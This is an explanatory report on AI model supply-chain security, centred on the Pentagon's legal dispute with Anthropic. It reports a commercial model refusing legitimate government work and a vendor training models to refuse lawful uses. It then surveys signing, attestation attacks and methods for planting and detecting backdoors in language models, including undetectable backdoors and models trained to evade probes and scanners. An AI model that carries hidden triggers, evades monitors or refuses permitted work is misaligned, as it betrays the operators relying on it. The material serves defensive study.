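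The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the incident that the government cited repeatedly in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that safety training can interfere with legitimate government work, but it is little guide to how the military's version behaves.

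Katsas also wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. But the undisputed evidence in the California case was that the military's usage policy is purely contractual and that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic cannot enforce the policy on an installed copy but could train a later model to refuse the forbidden tasks.

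The government had abandoned its claim about installed copies in this case too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. "Push" is misleading, because according to the California evidence Anthropic can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it.

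Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive manipulation, because it comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. On the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for leaning on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

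### Which side has the better argument

The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability. If a weapon or an intelligence system fails at a critical moment, it makes no difference to the people depending on it whether the cause was sabotage or a well-meant safety rule. Tests cover only some of the situations a war will produce. Training on broad principles makes failures harder to predict, because even Anthropic may not be able to list in advance every request that a principle such as respect for privacy would lead Claude to refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

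But this is true of every large language model, including those the Pentagon bought instead. Anthropic differs in having named two lawful uses it wants to prevent, which gives it a motive to train against them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but a less convincing reason to treat Anthropic as a security threat. A vendor with the same wishes could hide them and train its model the same way, and punishing a company that discloses its limits gives other vendors a reason to hide theirs.

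Anthropic's best argument is that the majority's reading has no obvious limit. National Law Review notes that an online software service can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and that any developer who can push updates could "manipulate" its product. Either could now count as a supply chain risk. Most vendors in this report would qualify, including makers of self-updating browsers and operating systems.

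The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after declaring it dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. The Pentagon could reply that it needed time to replace Claude and accepted some risk in the meantime. It reconsidered the designation in June and upheld it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

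### Reaching into an installed copy and shaping the next one

Both rulings are consistent with the same technical facts. Anthropic cannot access a copy of its model on the Pentagon's systems, but it decides how its next model will behave.

| | Reaching into an installed copy | Shaping the next model |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor needs | A connection to the machine, or control of the servers or update channel | Only control of the training |
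| How the customer can prevent it | Close the connections and hold the files itself | Keep the old model |
| How the customer can detect it | Compare hashes and read the network logs | Test the new model before installing it |
| What happened in this case | The Pentagon claimed it in March and later dropped the claim | Nobody disputes that Anthropic could do it, and nobody has shown that it did so secretly |

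A customer can close off the first route almost entirely on its own, but it can only postpone the second. The Pentagon could have kept running the same copy of Claude for years, but it would eventually have wanted a better model. It would then have had to accept whatever Anthropic had trained into that model, persuade Anthropic to change it, or find another supplier. The vendor's influence therefore comes mostly from the customer's need for the next version.

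The two routes overlap somewhat, because every installed copy was once the next model to be delivered. A vendor could train in a date-triggered backdoor like SilentCall, which would change the model's behaviour during an operation even though the vendor had no access to it. Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach installed copies does not rule this out. The only safeguards are testing before installation, which can reveal a limited amount, and trust in the people who trained the model.

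The engineering company would face the same problem with any vendor that installed a closed model on its server. It could check for itself that the machine accepts no outside connections. Before signing, it should ask how long it may keep running a version it likes, whether the vendor will disclose what it has trained the model to refuse, and whether it can test a new version before giving up the old one.

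### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings by smaller panels in three major cases since 2018, though three is few cases to base a prediction on.

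The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force because Lin's ruling does not affect it. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still buy it.

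## Hashes, signatures and hardware attestation

In the Pentagon case, the evidence about who could access an installed copy of Claude consisted mostly of sworn statements. Technical checks can replace some of that testimony. An operator can combine several checks, but each leaves some questions unanswered.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | The files match a list | An attacker may have written the list |
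| Verifying a signature on the list | The holder of a certain key or account approved the list | The signer may be dishonest, or a thief may have the key |
| Repeating a conversion | The quantised file came from the stated weights | The stated weights may be harmful |
| Hardware attestation | A chip reported that a machine had loaded certain software | The software may have flaws, or someone may have forged the report |
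| Recomputing answers | The stated model produced the answers | The stated model may be harmful |

### Hashing 140 GB

A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. A processor that hashes 2 GB per second needs 70 seconds to hash it, and just over two seconds to hash the engineering company's 4.7 GB file. The disk is often slower than the processor, so it matters when the hashing happens. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) downloaded 140 GB of test files to a cloud machine with a modest disk, which took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything back from the disk.

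Signing tools can also cut large files into 1 GB pieces, hash the pieces in parallel and then hash the list of results. A change to any bit changes one piece's hash and therefore the final hash. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing the 263 GB repository of Llama-3.1-70B this way took 167 seconds. Signing the result added less than a second.

### Signing without a permanent key

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains the hash of every file in the bundle and one signature over the whole list. The publisher does not have to change or repackage the model, and can sign with its own key, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore, a signing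 service built for open-source software.

Sigstore spares publishers from guarding a private key for years. Signing a model with it takes seven steps:

1. The publisher's signing program hashes the files and writes the list.
2. The publisher logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the login.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
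4. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the key to the account and typically expires after ten minutes.
5. The program signs the list and discards the private key.
6. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which is a public register designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Rekor returns proof that it has recorded this one.
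7. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and log proof with the model.

The customer's program recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks the log proof. Apart from the hashing, these steps take about six milliseconds. The certificate has expired by the time of this check, but the time of the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. The customer also has to specify which account should have signed, because otherwise a valid signature from anyone would pass.

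The log proof is small because Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of a billion, Rekor supplies only about 30 hashes, which take up less than 1 kB.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for other people's websites. Engineers responded by creating transparency logs, public records where a site's owner can look for certificates they never requested. A model publisher can watch the Rekor log in the same way, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests that this could expose a release signed by a rogue employee. The log does not block such a release, so it helps only if someone checks it.

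A thief can still misuse Sigstore by stealing a login instead of a key. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle in which the hub signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers do no extra work, but anyone who steals a publisher's login can also produce valid signatures. The risk is realistic, since researchers once found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. If a publisher signs on its own computers, with an account unconnected to the hub, a thief must break into two systems.

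### Who signs and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs its Granite models, including the Granite 4.0 releases on Hugging Face, but still calls the feature experimental. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells customers to verify a Sigstore signature from a particular IBM account for Granite 4.2 and earlier, and a conventional certificate from 5.0 onwards. A company that upgrades to 5.0 therefore has to change its verification program at the same time. Otherwise verification will fail, and if the program only logs the failure and carries on, the company will run the new model unverified.

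Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with GPG, an older tool that requires them to manage their own keys. Jiang and colleagues (2023) and Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) found that publishers had signed changes to fewer than 2% of models. PyPI offered a similar option but dropped it because few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

The publishers do not report how many customers verify a download, but probably few do, because the work is mostly manual. NVIDIA's inference software compares checksums automatically, but these mainly guard against damaged downloads. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate step for the customer.

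Kliukovkin explains why automatic checks often miss the weights on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Operators can make Kubernetes refuse unsigned containers, but the model usually isn't in the container. A helper program downloads it after Kubernetes has made that decision. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a popular platform for serving models, verify the download inside the helper program. The proposal, which was still under review in July 2026, deals with several ways that such a check can fail:

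- An attacker who can replace the model can also delete its signature, so a missing signature has to stop the server from starting. A setting that only prints a warning gives no protection.
- An attacker can substitute an older signed version, or a different model from the same publisher. The operator's rule should therefore include the model's name and version as well as the signer.
- The check happens once. Another program with access to the folder could change the files afterwards, and a restarted server may reuse stored files without a new check.

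Operators also tend to sign only part of the bundle. Arif and colleagues found that their wrapper attack failed only when they signed all of it. They note that people leave templates and configuration files unsigned because they treat them as code they will keep editing. The engineering company could avoid this by signing its own bundle, including the template, adapter and system prompt, after testing and again after each approved edit.

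### Records of how a model was made

A signature shows who released a model but not how they made it. An AI bill of materials lists the ingredients, such as the base model, datasets, software and licences. A provenance record states that a particular process turned certain inputs into a certain output, and includes a hash of each input and of the output. Whoever ran the process signs the record.

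The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, wants publishers to sign this kind of information along with the files (*Signing ML Artifacts*, 2025). Maruseac and colleagues say OpenSSF is working with CoSAI to extend OpenSSF's signature format to cover training data sources, the model's version and the hardware used. When they wrote, the format reserved a section for these details but did not yet support them.

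A valid signature doesn't prove that a record is true, and training data is especially hard for outsiders to verify because most developers keep it private. As a partial solution, a developer can publish a single hash that commits it to a list of all its training documents. It can later prove that a particular document is or isn't on the list without revealing the others. The method uses another Merkle tree, with each entry sealed and the order scrambled. In tests, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving that one was present took tens of microseconds. But a dishonest developer could leave poisoned documents off the list and train on them anyway.

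### Quantising a signed model

Quantising a model produces a file with a new hash, but a provenance record could connect that file to the signed weights it came from. Liu and Tsai examined what the existing formats require. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, records the hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the conversion program. CycloneDX, a format for bills of materials, lists a model's components. Neither requires the publisher to include the calibration file or to describe how it built the conversion program in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it.

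A calibration file records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, and the conversion program uses it to decide where to round most carefully. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one with the same sample text and the same version of the software. None of the new file's 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, yet the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply its own calibration file and include its hash in the signed record.

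If a verifier accepts small differences, an attacker can hide changes among them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, up to about two million small, randomly placed changes could pass for ordinary rounding differences if the verifier did not know how the publisher had built the converter. A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the change.

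Rebuilding a random sample of the file is also weak against a small, targeted change. If an attacker has changed m blocks out of N and the verifier rebuilds k blocks, the chance of finding at least one changed block is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

If six blocks have changed, the verifier would have to rebuild 39% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, so it is simpler to rebuild the whole file.

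Liu and Tsai therefore recommend that publishers sign a record of every input, and that independent volunteers repeat the conversion and post their results in a public log that ordinary users can consult. Debian, a Linux distribution, shows that this can work at scale, since more than 96% of its packages come out identical in its rebuild tests. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made the main GGUF formats match across the two types of processor they tested. The setting raised perplexity by 0.06%, which was within chance variation, but it was still not the default in llama.cpp as of September 2026.

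### Attestation on a GPU

A customer who rents a machine cannot rely on hashing its files, because the host controls the operating system and could show the customer one file while serving another. Confidential computing is meant to solve this. The processor encrypts part of the machine's memory with keys the host does not have, so the host cannot read that memory or change it at will. Engineers call this protected area a trusted execution environment.

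Attestation then lets the customer verify what is running inside the area:

1. **Secure boot.** The chip runs start-up software only if it has an approved signature, and each piece of software verifies the next.
2. **Measured boot.** Before each piece starts, the machine hashes it and combines the result with a stored value: new value = H(old value, hash of the piece). Software can add to this value but cannot reset it, so the final value depends on everything that ran, in order.
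3. **Connecting the GPU.** The graphics processor starts in a confidential mode, and its driver, inside the CPU's protected area, opens a secure session with it, as ACM Queue describes for NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can also encrypt the links between up to eight GPUs.
4. **Evidence.** The customer sends a random number, so that the host cannot replay an old report. The CPU and GPU each return a signed report of their measurements. According to NVIDIA, the GPU's signing key is fixed in the chip during manufacture, and software cannot read it.
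5. **Verification.** The customer, or a service acting for them, confirms that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers and compares the measurements with the expected values.
6. **Release.** Only then does the customer send anything secret, such as prompts or the key that decrypts the weights.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that these measurements cover the software the machine loads at launch. They do not automatically cover a weight file that the server opens later. To attest the weights, the operator has to include their expected hash in the measured software and make that software reject any other file. Attestation also does not show that the software is safe, since a server running an old, vulnerable version of Diffusers could still produce a valid attestation.

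The same hardware could support claims about how a developer made a model. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes using Intel processors and H100 GPUs to attest to properties of generative models. A developer would find it harder to submit a false list of training data if protected software had hashed the data as it was used.

Confidential mode slows the traffic between chips but not the calculations inside the GPU, so the slowdown depends on how much data a job moves between chips. *GPU Confidential Computing* cites a 2024 benchmark in which answering requests on an H100 took less than 7% longer in most cases, and almost no longer with large models and long texts. Training across several GPUs exchanges data constantly, and the paper cites slowdowns of up to 41 times for it. Confidential mode is therefore usually practical for an operator who only wants to serve a model.

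### Attacks on attestation

An attacker who can open the machine can exploit two weaknesses in server memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, and the processor cannot check whether the bytes it reads back are the latest ones.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University exploited the first weakness with an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's memory modules and their slots, watched the encrypted traffic and recovered secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with such a key can sign false reports. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's system, so an AI model could run on a GPU with no protection while the customer received a valid attestation.

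In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited the second weakness with a device that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the protected machine continues with old data. They used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's system, but the effect on AMD's was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs under $200. The attacker also needs control of the server's software and a short time alone with the hardware.

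The manufacturers do not regard these as flaws they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a robust hardware fix is unlikely soon. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted these attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

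It therefore matters who has the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that a cloud company usually both runs the software and keeps the hardware, and that the design treats the company as untrusted in the first role but depends on its honesty in the second. A customer of a large, well-guarded data centre is exposed mainly to dishonest insiders there. A vendor that installs encrypted weights on a customer's premises is much more exposed, because the customer can open the server at any time.

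Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious host could alter the machine's start-up firmware so that the memory protection never took effect, although the processor reported that it had. The host could then read protected memory and forge attestation reports, and the attack worked every time. AMD has issued firmware updates, so customers should refuse machines that run older firmware.

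A genuine attestation report can mislead a customer about where the data is going, because it identifies the software and not the particular server. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker who has compromised one machine can divert a customer's connection to that machine while the customer believes they have verified a legitimate server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including the system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

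AMD's attestation reports and Sigstore's default signatures both use elliptic curves, so the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 might affect both. Publishers can at least re-sign their models with a newer method.

### Recomputing the answers

An auditor with a copy of the weights can check a host without trusting its hardware by recomputing its answers. This examines each token of a particular answer, whereas the statistical tests used on APIs compare batches of answers. In *DiFR* (2025), the host commits to a full specification, including the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed, which determines all the random choices. The auditor runs the same input through the model and tests whether the host's answer differs by more than harmless rounding would explain.

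A model gives each possible next token a score. One common way to choose with some randomness is to add a random number to each score and pick the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers. Suppose the totals are 5.31 for "culvert" and 4.10 for "pipe", and rounding differs by about 0.01 between two graphics processors. An honest host could not have chosen "pipe". If the totals were 5.31 and 5.305, rounding could change the choice, so a mismatch would mean little. *DiFR* reported that this kind of comparison could distinguish 4-bit quantised models from the originals almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens of output.

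The auditor can recompute a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a host uses a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The host must not know in advance which answers the auditor will sample, and the auditor needs the exact input, including any hidden system prompt. The host also must not be able to choose the seed afterwards, or it could search for one that made the cheaper model's answer look right.

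Needing the weights is a bigger restriction, since only the developer or someone it trusts can recompute a closed model's answers. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, could remove this restriction. The host would publish a commitment to its weights and attach a proof to each answer. If the engineering company rented a model, it could then confirm that the model in June was the one it had tested in January. But Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that proving a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 15 minutes, while a GPU normally finishes the run itself in about a second. Proving that a developer trained a model as stated is harder still, and no proof system has been practical for training large models.

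### A valid signature on a tampered model

In 2024 ByteDance reportedly dismissed an intern for interfering with a model's training. If someone in that position planted a backdoor and nobody noticed, the developer would sign the finished model as usual.

If the engineering company downloaded that model, every hash would match the list, the signature would come from the right account, and Rekor would have a record of it. A volunteer who repeated the quantisation would get an identical file. Attestation would correctly show that the server had loaded the approved software and weights. An auditor who recomputed the answers would find that even the harmful ones matched, because the auditor's copy would contain the same backdoor.

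The signature becomes useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. The log records which account signed the model and when, and operators can search their machines for the hash of the bad version. Until then, an operator can find the backdoor only by studying the model itself.

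## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

Verifying a model's hashes and signatures doesn't show how it will behave on untested inputs. Testing with random prompts can easily miss a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a rare trigger. If a fraction p of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, 100,000 random prompts will all miss it about 90% of the time. A tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and might then have to notice a single strange answer among them.

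An attacker can choose a much rarer trigger, such as a string of ten lower-case letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so a tester almost certainly won't type the right one by chance. Random testing works best against triggers that turn up in ordinary use, such as a year or the name of a city. The Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model have the same limitation.

### Backdoors that no test can find

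Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can build a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company secretly wants to sell approvals. It can do this with digital signatures:

1. The company trains an honest model and generates a private key and a matching public key.
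2. It adds a component that contains the public key. The component treats one part of every loan application as a message and another part as a signature on that message.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary application, the honest model's decision stands. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the decision with an approval.
4. The company uses its private key to work out which minor details a paying customer should change so that the application contains a valid signature.

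The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor. If that takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, a common security target, a tester making a billion attempts per second would need about 10²² years.

"Undetectable" here means black-box undetectable: anyone who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot, with realistic computing power, find an input on which the altered model and the honest one differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 do not undermine the theorem, because an attacker can pick an unaffected signature scheme.

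A bank that holds the weights might recognise the signature-checking component, although it still couldn't find an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also designed a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who can read every weight, which is white-box undetectability. They proved this for two simple kinds of network, one of which makes its decision with this formula:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

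The trainer draws each list of weights gᵢ and each offset bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers, k, and draws the gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is nearly always close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding k to any input then shifts nearly every angle by about an odd number of half turns, which flips the signs of the cosines and reverses the decision. An auditor could distinguish these gᵢ from honestly drawn ones only by solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible even for quantum computers. The trainer has tampered only with the random numbers, so an auditor who checked the training code and data would find nothing wrong.

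Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this attack in September 2026 with two ordinary Python numerical libraries (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). Their statistical tests of the weights and of the model's behaviour found no evidence of a difference from clean models.

### Why the theorem does not cover every backdoor

The white-box proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes, but a language model has dozens of layers and training changes nearly all of them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to some deeper networks, where even a detector with unlimited computing power would do little better than guess. The first layer of these networks must still be random and frozen, and the later layers must neither stretch nor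 shrink differences between inputs too much. Their backdoor is also narrower, letting its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. They add that the 2022 cosine backdoor is weak, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the secret one.

Other researchers have extended the result to language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but is extremely hard to understand. This technique remains impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026).

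These proofs also assume an attacker who builds the network's parts or chooses its random numbers. Most demonstrated attacks on language models instead train the model on poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker cannot get cryptographic protection. The attacker's program trains a model to tell examples with the trigger from examples without it. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same program and obtain the same rule. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the poisoned model to learn, so the attack fails.

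Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew. When a hard cryptographic problem protected the rule's secret, both rates stayed at chance.

This argument assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. The engineering company would have none when it downloaded a suspicious model, though it might find some in its logs after an incident. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly. It shows that a defender could in principle recover a trigger planted through data poisoning, but not that a practical scanner will find it.

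### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft researchers published the best-known practical scanner in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner uses this to find the trigger without knowing what it is or what it does:

1. Give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and let it continue 510 times under different sampling settings. The model writes the user's message itself, and a backdoored model often repeats a poisoned example.
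2. Collect the fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. Add each fragment to a few ordinary questions and score its effect. A trigger tends to make the answers less varied and quite unlike the normal ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Try the ten best fragments on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The researchers compared it with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's target text instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt.

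| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |

In a harder test, the trigger made the model write insecure code instead of a fixed sentence. The scanner caught five of the six models. For one of them, it found a phrase unlike the real trigger that still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Many backdoors respond to approximate triggers, which helps the tester. In the small Gemma model, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

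Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would cause trouble on a whole model hub. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor and the scanner caught 88% of those, scanning a million models would produce 88 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. But this scanner returns a phrase that a person can test on the model, so its false alarms are much easier to resolve than if it only labelled models "suspicious".

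Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. An attacker could also train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested trigger searches on a larger scale, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender in these tests knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no clean version of the model. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke this behaviour found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

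Hughes and colleagues had more success with a simple search. They tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on some 150 prompts each, and the trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. A real tester would not know the trigger, however, and would have to try every possibility. At 150 prompts each, testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair of them takes 86 billion. Many of the poisoned models had also become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which may be a warning sign that takes less computation to check.

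Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to identify exactly, but a search can still find clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a version of Llama 2 that misbehaves when a prompt starts with a deployment tag. The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but an investigator would have known to look at prompts about deployment.

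IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied the problem for several years in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) concludes that searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but that large language models remain an unsolved problem. It also reports that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident. For example, an image classifier may learn that cows always stand on grass. An outsider can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a scanner may flag a model that nobody has tampered with.

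### Probes on internal activations

A backdoored model has to recognise its trigger before it can act on it, and this leaves traces in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A linear probe combines these numbers into a single score, using a weighted sum with fixed weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes worked despite being trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger.

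An operator can run a probe while the model is in use, without having to guess the trigger in advance. But if a probe wrongly flagged 1% of requests, a company with 10,000 daily requests would have about 100 false alarms to investigate each day. The results for probes come from models that researchers had backdoored themselves. An attacker who knows about a probe can also train the model to evade it.

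*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the activations of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Features of these activations separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so an operator could not rely on switching them off to remove the backdoor.

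Attention also contains clues to backdoors in models that process both images and text. *EntropyScan* (2026) uses the entropy of a model's visual attention, which roughly measures how widely that attention spreads across a picture. On 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, it caught 97.3% of the backdoored ones with no false alarms. The researchers had trained each clean model with the same settings as a backdoored counterpart, which made the comparison fair but doesn't show how the method would handle the variety of clean models on a public hub.

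### Comparing a new version with its predecessor

If a model was fine-tuned from a base model that the operator trusts, the operator can subtract the base weights from the model's weights and examine only what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this to look for triggers without running the suspect model. The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changed weights in the early layers react to it. These scores alone do not identify the trigger, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to raise the scores of the same tokens. The token rankings of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore also scores at least five clean fine-tuned versions, and reports the token whose score in the suspect model is furthest above normal.

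The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It also flagged two of six clean models at first, but none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the changes. An attacker who trained the model to minimise the method's score as well reduced the method's success to zero, and the backdoor still worked every time.

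Larger models are also harder to test. Khilar cites work on detecting malicious adapters from their weights, in which the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for those with 7 billion.

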